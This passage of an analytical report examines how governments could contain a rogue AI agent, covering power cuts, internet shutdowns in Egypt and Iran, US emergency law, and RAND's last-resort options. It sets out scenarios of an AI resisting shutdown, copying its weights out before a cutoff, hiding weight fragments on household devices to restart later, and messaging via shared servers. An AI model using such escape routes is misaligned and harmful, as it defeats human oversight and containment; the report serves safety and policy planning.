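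However, the caveat is hard to dismiss in the study's own example. The agent has weeks to prepare, access to hundreds of organisations and a growing income, so it could presumably move to rented computers elsewhere if it could copy the weights. The example is most convincing if something prevents the copying, such as tight limits on how much data can leave the machines that store the weights. Those limits might then do more to contain the agent than any control over the electricity supply.

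Colgan and colleagues also criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. This criticism applies to the AI Kill Switch Act. In the study's example, the mid-sized firm would probably fall below the bill's revenue threshold, while the developer might be covered but cannot switch off the agent.

Even a successful power cut would leave the weights intact on the site's disks, whereas an electromagnetic pulse can destroy electronics. The agent's software might restart automatically when the power came back, so responders would need to remove or isolate the disks before restoring the supply. The power cut would also erase the machines' working memory, which might include the only record of where else the agent had been.

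## Internet shutdowns in Egypt and Iran, and the legal power for one in the United States

If officials can't switch off the machines an agent is running on, they can try to isolate those machines by cutting the network. Colgan and colleagues place this one step below a power cut on their ladder, and they describe doing it at a single site. Several governments have cut whole countries off from the internet, usually during protests or wars, and researchers have measured how quickly the networks went down and how much traffic still got through.

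### How a government takes a country offline

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks run by different companies, universities and agencies. Neighbouring networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of addresses they can reach. These announcements, called routes, are passed from network to network until routers everywhere can direct traffic to those addresses. If a provider withdraws its routes, its addresses become unreachable within minutes, although its cables and computers still work. Some machines behind it may still send data out, but the replies can't reach them.

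A government can also leave the routes in place and have routers discard the traffic. This is harder for outsiders to detect because the public routing records don't change, as Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues explain in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*.

| Method | What happens | Possible way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking domain names | The system that turns website names into numeric addresses gives no answer or a false one | Use the numeric address, or a name server abroad |
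| Filtering traffic | Routers discard data according to its address, type or content | Disguise the data, or send it through a permitted service |
| Withdrawing routes | Other networks no longer know how to reach the addresses | Use a satellite, or a provider whose routes are still up |
| Switching off mobile service | Phones lose data and often calls | Use a fixed line |

Blocking domain names or switching off phone masts would do little against an AI agent in a data centre, because the agent can store numeric addresses and the data centre connects by fibre-optic cable. Officials would have to filter the agent's traffic or withdraw the routes to its network.

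### Egypt, January and February 2011

Protests against President Hosni Mubarak began on January 25, 2011, and users soon reported that they could not reach Twitter. On January 27 the government ordered a complete internet shutdown. Dainotti and colleagues reconstructed it from public routing records.

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| January 27, 20:00 | 2,928 Egyptian routes are visible |
| 20:24 | The first 15 disappear |
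| 22:12 | The main cut begins; about 2,500 routes vanish within 20 minutes |
| 23:30 | 176 routes are left |
| January 31, 20:46 | A provider that had stayed online loses all 83 of its routes |
| February 2, 09:29 to 09:56 | More than 2,500 routes return |

Renesys, a company that monitored internet routing, had reported about 3,500 withdrawn routes, according to LWN's *Egypt Leaves the Internet* (2011). The academic count may be lower because it includes only routes that disappeared from every monitoring point and stayed withdrawn.

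The government could act this fast because it had few companies to deal with. Six networks carried most of Egypt's routes, and the largest belonged to the state. Most or all of the undersea cables led to a single building, the Ramses Exchange, which was also the state telecommunications company's main connection point. Network Computing's *Egypt Takes $90 Million Hit From Internet Blackout* explains that the regulator had strong control over the private operators through their licences.

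Noor Data Networks was apparently the provider that stayed online until January 31. CircleID (2011) listed it as unaffected on January 28, with no change in its number of routes. Its customers included the stock exchange and the National Bank of Egypt, which may be why the government spared it at first. The cables that carry traffic between Europe and Asia through Egypt also seemed unaffected, according to a Renesys post copied in Infowarrior's *Egypt Leaves the Internet too*. The few Egyptian routes that used IPv6, a newer format for internet addresses, stayed up throughout, probably because somebody overlooked them.

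The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimated that the shutdown cost Egypt about $90 million, or $18 million a day. AP's *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011) reports that the blocked services made up 3–4% of the economy. The estimate is a minimum because it covers only lost telecommunications and internet revenue. CIPESA's *OECD estimates economic impact of shutting down internet and mobile phone services* (2011) notes that it leaves out losses in businesses that depended on the connection, such as online shops, tourism and call centres. Brookings (2016) adds that hospitals and factories lost access to online information.

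The shutdown also failed politically. The protests intensified, and Mubarak resigned on February 11.

### Iran's shutdowns from 2019 to 2026

Iran has cut its internet connections repeatedly, and its methods have changed. The table draws on *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) and *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026).

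| Shutdown | Main method | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019, about 6 days | Withdrawing some routes and filtering | Share of Iran's address blocks with a route fell from 85% to 55% |
| September 2022, about 2 weeks | Nightly cuts to mobile service, roughly 100 hours in all | Fixed lines stayed on |
| June 2025, about 2 weeks | Filtering | International traffic fell by about 90% |
| January 8–25, 2026 | Filtering | Computers visible from abroad fell by 98% |
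| March 1–May 26, 2026 | Filtering | Computers visible from abroad fell to about 1% of normal |

The last of these is Iran's longest recorded shutdown, at 86 days. Amjadi (2026), in *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran*, counts 88 days, probably starting from February 28, when US and Israeli military operations began and monitoring groups first saw the connection fail. NetBlocks, one of those groups, measured connectivity at about 4% of the usual level. Aceto and colleagues report an estimate of about 1% a day later.

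Throughout both shutdowns in 2026, most Iranian routes remained in the world's routing tables. The state company that runs the main international gateway discarded the traffic there. When service returned on May 26, about 430 address blocks became reachable within the same 18 hours from test computers in Istanbul, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Singapore and New York. One central switch seems the most likely explanation.

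Even careful measurements of a shutdown can mislead. After each restoration, a scan of the internet appeared to find 3.6 times as many Iranian computers as before, but Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka showed that equipment at the gateway was generating false replies for roughly 3 million addresses. Officials who cut off an agent would need several independent tests to know whether the cutoff was working.

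Iran has built a National Information Network that can keep banks, government offices and local websites running while the country is cut off from the global internet. The network is the main reason Iran can sustain a shutdown for months. But in the first days of January's shutdown, the authorities also cut domestic connections and landline service.

Some networks that appeared to have survived Iran's shutdown had never depended on the state gateway. Five of the 15 address blocks belonging to the Iranian video company SabaIdea stayed reachable because they ran through a British content delivery network, which stores copies of websites around the world.

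People inside Iran also used Starlink, a satellite internet service. Activists had smuggled in about 50,000 terminals since 2022, although owning one is illegal. The government jammed the signal, and some areas lost up to 80% of their data, while others had little trouble. In three days, more than 72,000 people downloaded Noghteha, an app that passes messages between nearby phones by Bluetooth. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that Bitcoin activity rose from roughly 20% of its normal level to more than 75% by the end of the long shutdown, while internet traffic stayed below 1%. Some people evidently could still connect to the outside world, though they can't be identified from the data.

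After the January shutdown, Iran moved to an allowlist, so people could use approved services and the gateway blocked the rest. Traffic returned to only about a quarter of its earlier level. *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) reports that in late June, a month after the longer shutdown ended, Instagram and TikTok were still hard to reach and connections were slower than before.

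Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016) estimates that a disruption costs a country with a medium level of internet use $6.6 million a day for every 10 million people. At that rate, 86 days would cost Iran, which has roughly 90 million people, about $5 billion. This figure is very rough because the rate is ten years old and meant for short disruptions, and the war was damaging the economy anyway.

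### What US law allows

The broadest US power over communications is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. Its text, in the US Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, treats radio and wire differently:

- The president can close any radio station after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or any "other national emergency". This would presumably cover mobile phone masts and satellite ground stations.
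- The president can close a wire facility only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. Congress added this power in January 1942, just after the United States entered the Second World War.

This division is poorly suited to a rogue AI incident. Data centres communicate mainly through fibre-optic cables, which the Act's definition of wire communication appears to include. In peacetime, the president could therefore shut down responders' phones but not the cables the agent is using. Government lawyers might argue that an AI attack on power stations amounts to a threat of war, but that argument would be weak if no foreign state was behind the attack.

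The section's penalties for companies are also weak. A company that disobeys faces a fine of at most $5,000, while the AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $20 million a day. Owners can claim compensation if the government uses or controls their equipment, but the text doesn't clearly provide for any if the government only shuts it down.

JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), a commentary by the telecommunications lawyer Frederick Joyce, objects that the law never defines "war" or "national emergency" and gives Congress no say. The first objection is fair, but the second is too strong, because Congress can end an order about wire facilities by a concurrent resolution, which doesn't need the president's signature. However, a 1983 Supreme Court decision casts doubt on whether such resolutions are binding. Joyce also writes that no president has used the section's war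 powers, but the notes to the Code list an order of December 10, 1941, three days after Pearl Harbor, on the control of radio stations and priority for certain messages.

**Standard Operating Procedure 303**, adopted in March 2006, is a separate US government procedure for shutting off mobile service in an emergency. It can apply to a single tunnel or a whole metropolitan area. A state's homeland security adviser or a federal official asks for the shutdown, and a national coordination centre checks that the request is genuine and necessary before passing it to the phone companies. According to Boasberg (2013), in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security*, one purpose is to stop people from setting off bombs by phone.

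The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued for the full text under the Freedom of Information Act, and Judge James Boasberg ruled in its favor. An appeals court reversed that ruling in February 2015. Justia's *Electronic Privacy Info. v. DHS* (2015) explains that the government can withhold law enforcement records if releasing them might endanger someone's life, without identifying who would be in danger. The court later declined to reconsider, according to Benton's *Court won’t force US to divulge secret strategy*.

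The public therefore knows roughly who can ask for a shutdown but not the full criteria for granting one. Keeping the authentication codes secret makes sense, since a hoaxer or an AI agent could use them to cut off a city. The reason for also keeping the grounds for a shutdown secret is less clear. Bankston (2012), writing for the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the procedure "flatly unconstitutional" because of its effect on free speech. The 2015 ruling did not decide whether the procedure is constitutional, because the case was only about releasing the document.

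**The 2010 "kill switch" bill.** Senator Joe Lieberman's Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and impose protective measures on operators of critical infrastructure for 30 days at a time. Critics called it an internet kill switch. Its sponsors replied that it would be narrower than section 706, and the bill did require officials to choose the least disruptive measures that would work. But Egypt's shutdown made such assurances less convincing. Congress passed neither this bill nor a new version from February 2011, which expressly said that the president could not shut down the internet.

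### Why a US shutdown would be harder

The Egyptian government had to deal with a few large providers and one main exchange. The United States has thousands of networks with different owners, many exchanges, cables landing on both coasts, land links to Canada and Mexico, and satellite services. Its international traffic does not pass through a state gateway. Many companies also buy connections from several providers so that no single failure takes them offline.

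Some providers would challenge a shutdown order in court. An engineer who received one at 3 a.m. might also suspect a hoax, since an attacker would want to forge an order to disconnect the country.

Those obstacles make a complete shutdown unlikely, but a partial one would be easier. A few companies carry a large share of US traffic or own much of the cloud computing, and they could cut off millions of people if they cooperated. A partial shutdown might then cause most of the economic damage of a complete one without disconnecting the one small provider that the agent was using.

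At Deloitte's rate for highly connected countries, $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people, a nationwide shutdown would cost the United States about $800 million a day. Applying the OECD's 3–4% share to the US economy gives a loss closer to $3 billion a day. Both methods predate today's dependence on cloud services, and neither includes harm to people, such as patients who can't reach a doctor.

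### What a shutdown would do to a rogue AI

A shutdown would make it harder for an agent to copy itself. If its weights take up 500 gigabytes, or 4 trillion bits, the number of seconds needed to send them is 4 trillion divided by the connection speed in bits per second.

| Connection | Time to send one copy |
|---|---|
| Data centre link, 10 gigabits per second | About 7 minutes |
| Fast office link, 1 gigabit per second | About 67 minutes |
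| Satellite link, 20 megabits per second | About 2.3 days |
| The office link at 1% of its speed | About 4.6 days |

The main part of Egypt's internet shutdown took about 20 minutes, and that of Iran's in January 2026 took more than two hours. An agent on a fast connection could finish copying itself in that time if it noticed the first networks going offline. To prevent this, the main part of a shutdown would have to be much faster, or responders would have to block the agent's own connection beforehand.

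The last row shows the effect of a leak over a long shutdown. If the agent could still use 1% of a fast office connection, it could send 18 copies of itself in 86 days. It would need somewhere to run them, but blocking 99% of traffic would not prevent an agent that can wait from sending them.

Cutting the network could also separate an agent from its model. Many agents run as a small program that sends requests to a model in a data centre, so the program could not work without a connection. Egypt's shutdown provides some evidence for this. Dainotti and colleagues found signs that hijacked computers in Egypt had lost contact with the people controlling them and could not join a worldwide scan for vulnerable machines. But computers infected with the Conficker worm kept scanning, because each copy of the worm carried its own instructions.

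An agent with a local copy of its weights would be more like Conficker. It could keep working inside its building, where it could control machinery or damage files. A shutdown at the border would also leave it free to spread within the country. This would be a particular problem in the United States, which has more AI computing than any other country.

The hijacked Egyptian computers joined the scan soon after the internet came back. Responders to a rogue AI would therefore need to find and clean the affected machines during the shutdown, which is when their own tools would be hardest to use:

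- They could not download software fixes or send them to the owners of vulnerable machines.
- Many phone calls now travel over the internet, so they would lose calls as well as email.
- Card payments would fail in many shops, and some hospitals would lose access to records.
- Officials could not easily tell people what was happening or when service would return.

A national internet shutdown in July would have hindered the investigation, while the agents inside OpenAI would have kept running. Hugging Face's responders needed a downloadable model to read their logs, and OpenAI found the connection to its own agents partly through files in an outside account.

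Responders could prepare by storing fixes and models locally and by keeping radios or separate phone lines. Officials could also exempt emergency services from the shutdown, but every exemption is a route an agent might use. Iran's allowlist after the January shutdown included Gmail, ChatGPT and GitHub, where programmers share code. An agent could leave messages on GitHub, much as OpenAI's agents did on a shared software server.

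Vermeer examined a worldwide internet shutdown for RAND as one of three last resorts. It would close the routes abroad but leave local copies of the AI running.

### Cutting off one data centre, provider or border link

A narrower cut would usually achieve more for its cost.

| What officials cut | What it could stop | Who else loses service | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer's machines in a data centre | The agent's contact with anything outside | Almost nobody | Officials must find the right machines |
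| All links to one data centre | The same, without knowing which machines | Other tenants and their users | One missed cable or satellite link is enough |
| One internet provider | Copies on that provider's network reaching outside | All its customers, who may include hospitals | Customers with a second provider stay connected |
| A border link | Some copying to or from abroad | Anyone whose traffic uses the link | Traffic may take another route, and copies at home are unaffected |

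Disconnecting one provider can be quick. In Egypt's final cut, all 83 routes of the last large provider disappeared almost simultaneously, and no one had to find each of its customers. This also makes the measure indiscriminate, and the stock exchange and the banks went offline along with its other customers.

During a shutdown in Iran, a third of SabaIdea's address blocks stayed online through a single foreign connection. Anyone trying to isolate a data centre could miss a similar connection. In the Brown study's example, the agent controls the firm's billing account and could have ordered a second connection weeks earlier.

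The data centre's operator could use an allowlist, which would let a customer's machines contact only the addresses they need for their work. This would cost far less than a national gateway and could be in place before anything went wrong. It wouldn't work for a business whose agents research the open web, since they need to reach unpredictable addresses, but it would work for a company testing dangerous hacking skills.

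None of the narrow options will work well if officials don't know where the agent is. They might then feel pressure to cut off a whole region, but they wouldn't easily know which one. The Morris worm had already reached Milnet when that network was closed off in 1988, and an agent that copies itself quickly would leave officials even less time to act.

### Human rights and a limited emergency power

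A shutdown stops people from calling for help, finding relatives, working and reporting abuse by their government. International human rights law allows governments to restrict communication only if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Cutting off everyone in a country to isolate one computer program would be very hard to defend on those terms. The Brookings Institution counted some 81 shutdowns from July 2015 to June 2016, according to the Global Network Initiative's *New Report Reveals the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*. The initiative's board chair, Mark Stephens, urged governments not to see shutdowns "solely through a political or security lens".

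Security justifications for shutdowns also warrant distrust. Iran said its 2025 shutdown would deter Israeli cyberattacks, and the January 2026 shutdown came during mass protests. A government could just as easily claim, shortly before an election, that a rogue AI was spreading. The claim would be hard to check because the evidence would be technical and partly secret, and the people best able to refute it would be offline.

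Emergency controls can also outlast the emergency. After January's shutdown, a pilot scheme at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce offered access to the international internet to people who verified their identity in person and signed a pledge not to misuse it.

The case for giving a government some legal power is that it may act in an emergency anyway. In June the Commerce Department stretched export rules to restrict Anthropic's models because no law fitted the situation. A president facing a dangerous agent could stretch section 706 in the same way, though its limits don't suit the technology or the danger. Under a narrow law, carriers could recognise the order and citizens would have a standard for judging it.

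Such a law could require that:

- each order name particular machines, a building or a provider, and never a region or the whole country
- officials have evidence that an agent is operating there and that its operator can't or won't stop it in time
- emergency calls continue, and hospitals get a backup connection before the cut where possible
- a judge review the order within two days, and the order expire within a week unless the judge renews it
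- the government publish the order and its reasons once the danger has passed.

Civil liberties groups could reply that Congress rarely takes back a power and often widens it. This is a strong argument against any authority to disconnect a city or a country, because the potential for abuse is great and the benefit against a rogue AI is doubtful. The argument is weaker against a power to isolate one data centre, which would do little to silence a protest.

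Carriers could also practise a narrow shutdown by disconnecting one data centre for an hour, with its operator's agreement. The exercise would show how long the order takes to reach everyone and whether they missed any connections.

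## RAND's study of three last-resort options against a spreading AI

Disconnecting one data centre helps only if officials know which one to disconnect. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three options for the US government if copies of a hostile AI were already running worldwide: exploding nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics, shutting down the global internet, and sending out software to fight the AI. He doubts that any of them would work reliably.

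### The assumed emergency

Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread worldwide or soon will, and that officials have concluded it is an imminent, catastrophic threat to people at large and to the survival of the US government. The AI he imagines controls important infrastructure and can keep running without human maintenance.

He picked options that might have a worldwide effect and that the United States could conceivably carry out alone at short notice. He therefore left out cutting power to data centres, isolating parts of a network, and trying to deter or persuade the AI. He also dropped missile strikes and microwave weapons after a brief look, because they would be hard to use globally.

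For each option, Vermeer explains the reasoning, reviews the evidence and lists what would have to be true for it to work. He calls the paper preliminary, and it includes no experiments or probabilities. His method can expose a plan's weak points but can't show how likely the plan is to succeed.

Experts disagree about whether such an emergency could happen soon. In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Ortutay (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told her this was unlikely any time soon, because the best models need massive data centres just to run and few places could host them.

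Thickstun's objection is too strong when applied to a single copy of a model, since Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines in July. But if only a limited number of sites could host the AI, officials could list them and shut them down one by one. Vermeer agrees that narrower measures would be better whenever responders can identify specific targets.

### A nuclear pulse from space

When a nuclear weapon explodes high above the ground, its gamma rays knock electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which produces a powerful electromagnetic pulse. Practical Engineering's *How Would a Nuclear EMP Affect the Power Grid?* (2022) explains that the pulse reaches almost everywhere within line of sight of the explosion.

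The pulse has three parts, which Horton (2019), in *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*, describes for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body:

- **E1** rises to its peak in 2.5 billionths of a second and can reach 50,000 volts per metre. It can damage electronics.
- **E2** is much weaker and resembles a nearby lightning strike. EPRI expects it to have no effect on the transmission system.
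- **E3** is slower and resembles a severe solar storm. It can damage transformers and make the grid's voltage collapse.

Vermeer concentrates on E1 because it could destroy computers directly. Most of his figures come from *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP)* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010), a study of the danger to the US power grid. At the pulse's peak strength, a wire one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, which could permanently damage small components, and longer wires would pick up more.

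Buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, so the same short wire inside would pick up about 50 volts. Concrete and masonry give less protection. Many devices also have some built-in protection against static electricity, and Vermeer thinks large data centres may be especially well shielded. The pulse might therefore do less damage to the AI's computers than to the grid and to devices in ordinary houses.

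**Area covered.** A burst must generally be less than 100 kilometres up to produce the peak field on the ground. At that height, it could affect more than 1 million square kilometres, but the field would exceed 75% of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Dividing the area to be covered by 100,000 square kilometres gives a rough estimate of the number of bursts needed.

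| Area | Size in square kilometres | Bursts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Contiguous United States | About 8 million | About 80 (Vermeer estimates 50 to 100) |
| A tenth of the world's land | 15 million | 150 |
| All of the world's land | 150 million | 1,500 |

These are minimum figures because circular areas would have to overlap to leave no gaps. The bursts would also have to be spaced out so that the atmosphere could recover between them, and Vermeer doesn't know how long that would take. Copies of the AI in places not yet hit could use the time to move to shielded computers.

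**Likely damage.** In a 1962 test called Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* says the blast knocked out streetlights and telephone service in Hawaii. The test shows that a very high burst can do some damage far away, but it provides little evidence about how one would affect modern computers in a data centre.

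Experts also disagree about what a pulse would do to the grid. EPRI concluded in 2019 that a pulse could cause a regional voltage collapse but found no support for a nationwide blackout lasting months or years, according to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*. Participants in the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force replied in OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019) that relying on EPRI's methods would leave the grid without effective protection. EPRI studied only the transmission system, and Randy Horton warned in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* that a pulse "would hit everything".

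The option is unattractive under either view. If most of the grid survived, the AI would still have electricity. If the grid failed for months, people would lose water, food supplies and medical care, while data centres with working generators could have power for longer than many homes. Vermeer argues that the attack would make sense only if it harmed the AI more than it harmed people's ability to keep fighting it.

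For a worldwide effect, the United States would have to explode nuclear weapons over other countries, including nuclear powers. Those countries could easily mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. The United States could warn them first, but they might not believe the warning, since an AI might be forging messages. The United States has also joined a 1963 treaty that bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space.

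### Shutting down the worldwide internet

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to copy itself and for its copies to work together. Vermeer considers three methods, which officials could combine.

One option is for the Tier 1 networks, the small group of carriers that form the internet's backbone, to withdraw their routes all at once. This would make most of the internet unreachable. But there is no published list of these carriers, and most are probably based outside the United States. Automatic monitoring might also detect the change and reverse it.

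Officials could instead misuse BGPSec, a security system in which networks check a digital certificate before accepting a route. If officials revoked the large carriers' certificates, networks using BGPSec would reject those carriers' routes. But few networks use it. In a 2022 survey of members of a routing-security initiative, only 15% had reviewed or tested it, and the figure for other networks is probably lower.

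**Disabling domain names.** The domain name system depends on 13 root servers, run by 12 organisations. Nine of the organisations are headquartered in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so the US government would need relatively few partners.

The domain name system's root servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and many other servers store recent answers. Vermeer expects most lookups would fail only after about a day. In that time, an AI agent with a 1-gigabit-per-second connection could send about 21 copies of a 500-gigabyte model. The AI could also bypass the system by using stored numeric addresses, so disabling the system might hinder people more than the AI.

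**Cutting physical links.** There are more than 1,500 active internet exchanges and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to disconnect them all in time, but he suggests that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and important groups of cables could disrupt a large majority of traffic.

That estimate seems optimistic. Vermeer cites a 2016 estimate that 50–70% of all internet traffic passed through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, to show how concentrated traffic is, but such shares are hard to measure and this one is ten years old. He also acknowledges that large technology companies have private links and cables that bypass the public exchanges.

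The internet option hardly meets Vermeer's condition that the United States could act alone. Withdrawing the routes would require control of foreign carriers, and disconnecting the exchanges would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world. Only the attack on domain names comes close to meeting the condition, but a capable AI could avoid it more easily than the other methods.

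Gruetzemacher points out that a partial shutdown can disrupt an AI, though he expects the AI would probably continue to spread. Even a complete shutdown would not remove the existing copies.

### Sending software after the AI

Vermeer's third option is to release software that spreads from computer to computer, as the rogue AI does. He considers two kinds.

**Digital vermin** would be programs that break into computers and use up processing power on pointless calculations, leaving the AI too little to work with. They would have to change themselves as they spread, because the AI would try to remove them. Vermeer credits the idea to his RAND colleague Edward Geist.

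**Hunter/killer AI** would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. It would need the same ability to break into computers and enough skill to defeat an opponent that adapts.

Digital vermin would require very little knowledge of the AI itself, only of how to get into the machines it uses. Getting in could still be difficult if the AI had fixed the flaws it used to break in.

A hunter would need a reliable way to recognise its target. If the rogue AI were a stolen copy of a commercial model, its weights might be identical to those serving millions of customers, and the hunter would have to work out which copies were authorised. The rogue AI could also disguise its files or split them across several machines.

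Both kinds could become uncontrollable. Digital vermin could disable hospital computers as easily as those the AI uses, and programs that change themselves might lose the ability to respond to a stop command. Vermeer would ideally include a kill switch, but he warns that the rogue AI could find it and use it to destroy the vermin.

Vermeer calls both kinds "tool AI", meaning narrow systems with little or no independence, but a hunter that had to wait for human approval might lose to a rogue AI that didn't. If its makers gave it more independence, it could become a second rogue AI. Vermeer suspects that it may be impossible to make a hunter both strong enough and controllable.

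The hunter's makers could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to take computing power wherever it could. This advantage might make up for the limits on the hunter's independence, but it would shrink if the rogue AI had already taken over large data centres or had money to rent them.

Earlier worms give some reason for caution. In 2003, a worm called Welchia removed another worm, Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's fix, but it generated so much traffic that it disrupted the networks it was meant to help. The Morris worm had also overloaded computers by accident. Digital vermin would overload computers on purpose, so a similar mistake could be much harder to notice.

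Vermeer still considers AI tools relatively more likely to work than the other two options, although they are highly speculative. Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Vox that he broadly agreed with the paper but was even more sceptical about using AI to control AI. Nobody has built these tools yet, so governments would have to develop and test them well before an emergency, and a leaked or stolen copy could itself cause one.

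### How the options compare

The table draws on Vermeer's analysis, but he does not rate the options on a common scale, so the judgements are approximate.

| Option | Speed | Reach | Chance of success | Harm to people | Could the US act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear pulse | Fast for one burst; slower for many | About 100,000 square kilometres per burst at high strength | Very uncertain | Extreme, with a risk of nuclear war | Yes, but other nuclear powers might retaliate |
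| Withdrawing routes | Fast once the carriers cooperate | Most of the internet | Low | Very high | No |
| Disabling domain names | About a day | Worldwide | Low against a capable AI | Very high | Perhaps; nine of 12 operators are American |
| Cutting exchanges and cables | Slow | Much of the traffic, but never all | Low | Very high and slow to repair | No |
| Digital vermin | Unknown | Any computer they can enter | Speculative | Potentially very high | Yes, if it had the software |
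| Hunter/killer AI | Unknown | Any computer it can enter | Speculative, but perhaps better than the others | Lower if it stays under control | Yes, if it had the software |

Vermeer suggests that the government could release AI tools first, then shut down the internet to stop the rogue AI from spreading, and keep the nuclear pulse as an absolute last resort. But the options could interfere with one another. A hunter AI needs a network to reach its target, so it would have to be on every affected machine before the shutdown. A nuclear pulse could then damage the computers the hunter was using.

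### Gruetzemacher's framework

Gruetzemacher's framework of May 2026 covers a wider range of emergencies. He peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper and builds on Vermeer's work, so the two papers are not fully independent.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes catastrophes where people could regain control through extreme sacrifice from those where they never could. An emergency plan is useful only in the first case. For the second, he recommends changing infrastructure beforehand so that recovery remains possible. For example, robots could need regular authorisation from equipment that people control, and power stations could have physical shutdown controls that no hacker can override.

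He then divides the recoverable cases into adversarial ones, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control, and accidental ones. In an accidental case, many AI systems might compete for electricity or money so quickly that people can't intervene. His automatic circuit breakers are meant for these accidents.

Vermeer's three options are all for adversarial cases. Gruetzemacher sorts these cases by how capable the AI is and how deeply it has become embedded in infrastructure.

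| Capability | Spread | What it looks like | What it implies for Vermeer's options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | An AI resists shutdown but lacks the access to be hard to contain | None is needed |
| High | Low | A capable AI has just escaped and still depends on identifiable machines | Shutting down those machines quickly is far better |
| Low | High | Many simple agents copy themselves across cloud services and household devices | Hunter software or blocked domain names might help, because the agents adapt less well |
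| High | High | A capable AI controls important systems and has prepared for a response | This is Vermeer's scenario, in which all his options look weak |

Vermeer therefore tested his options only against the hardest of these cases. The second row also suggests that a quick, modest response could achieve more than an extreme one made a few days later.

Gruetzemacher's rule for when to escalate doesn't fit a spreading AI well. He proposes that officials use a measure once an incident has done about as much damage as the measure would. A national internet shutdown could cost billions of dollars within days, so under his rule an escaped AI that had done little harm would not yet justify one. By the time the damage reached the threshold, the AI could have spread too far for a shutdown to work. Officials would do better to compare the damage a measure would do with the damage they expect if they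 wait.

Responders may also struggle to tell accidental cases from adversarial ones in the first hours. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework is limited because it leaves out detection and verification. OpenAI misjudged its own incident this way in July and restarted its hacking tests too early. When responders are unsure, it seems safer to assume the system will adapt and to keep it shut down until they know more.

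An adversarial AI could restart even after a successful shutdown. Gruetzemacher imagines one that has hidden pieces of its weights on household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds reports that restrictions are ending, it restarts the AI. The surest protection would be to replace the equipment or never reconnect it, though he thinks governments are unlikely to do either.

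Gruetzemacher would use Vermeer's AI tools at this stage. He thinks they would act too slowly to contain the AI but could help remove it afterwards, which reverses Vermeer's order. A practical drawback is that responders might have to carry the hunter software to each disconnected site by hand.

One of Gruetzemacher's suggestions looks dangerous. He writes that plans may need to make a widespread shutdown the default if officials can't reach the people who control critical infrastructure. A rogue AI or a hostile country could then cause a national blackout by cutting communications. He recognises the general danger of false alarms and says automatic measures are mostly unsuitable at this level.

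### Whether preparation is worth more than a last resort

Vermeer and Gruetzemacher both conclude that governments should prepare before a crisis. Vermeer wants countries to plan together so that they can respond locally and quickly, and he stresses prevention. Gruetzemacher puts more weight on resilience, including food supplies and backup systems that would help people survive an emergency shutdown.

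The conclusion is plausible, but neither paper proves it. Vermeer considered only measures that one country could take at short notice, so it's not surprising that international planning looks better. He did not evaluate any method of prevention. Gruetzemacher did not estimate how much his proposals would cost or how much they would reduce the danger.

Protecting buildings and power lines against electromagnetic pulses could make a pulse less effective as a last resort, because it would also protect an AI that was using that infrastructure. A way to disconnect the world's exchanges quickly would make a global shutdown possible, but it would also give hackers and repressive governments a powerful new target.

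Gruetzemacher's strongest safeguards depend on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent AI couldn't overcome. This idea comes partly from another RAND paper, by Vermeer and Heitzenrater. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that if such safeguards worked, they would also stop people from using a superintelligent AI to seize power. But nobody can be sure that engineers have found every way around a safeguard, and an AI could still persuade a person to let it past.

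Gruetzemacher also hopes that good preparation would deter an AI from trying to take control. That would work only if the AI expected to do better by waiting, but he notes that an AI that knows its developer will soon replace it might take large risks.

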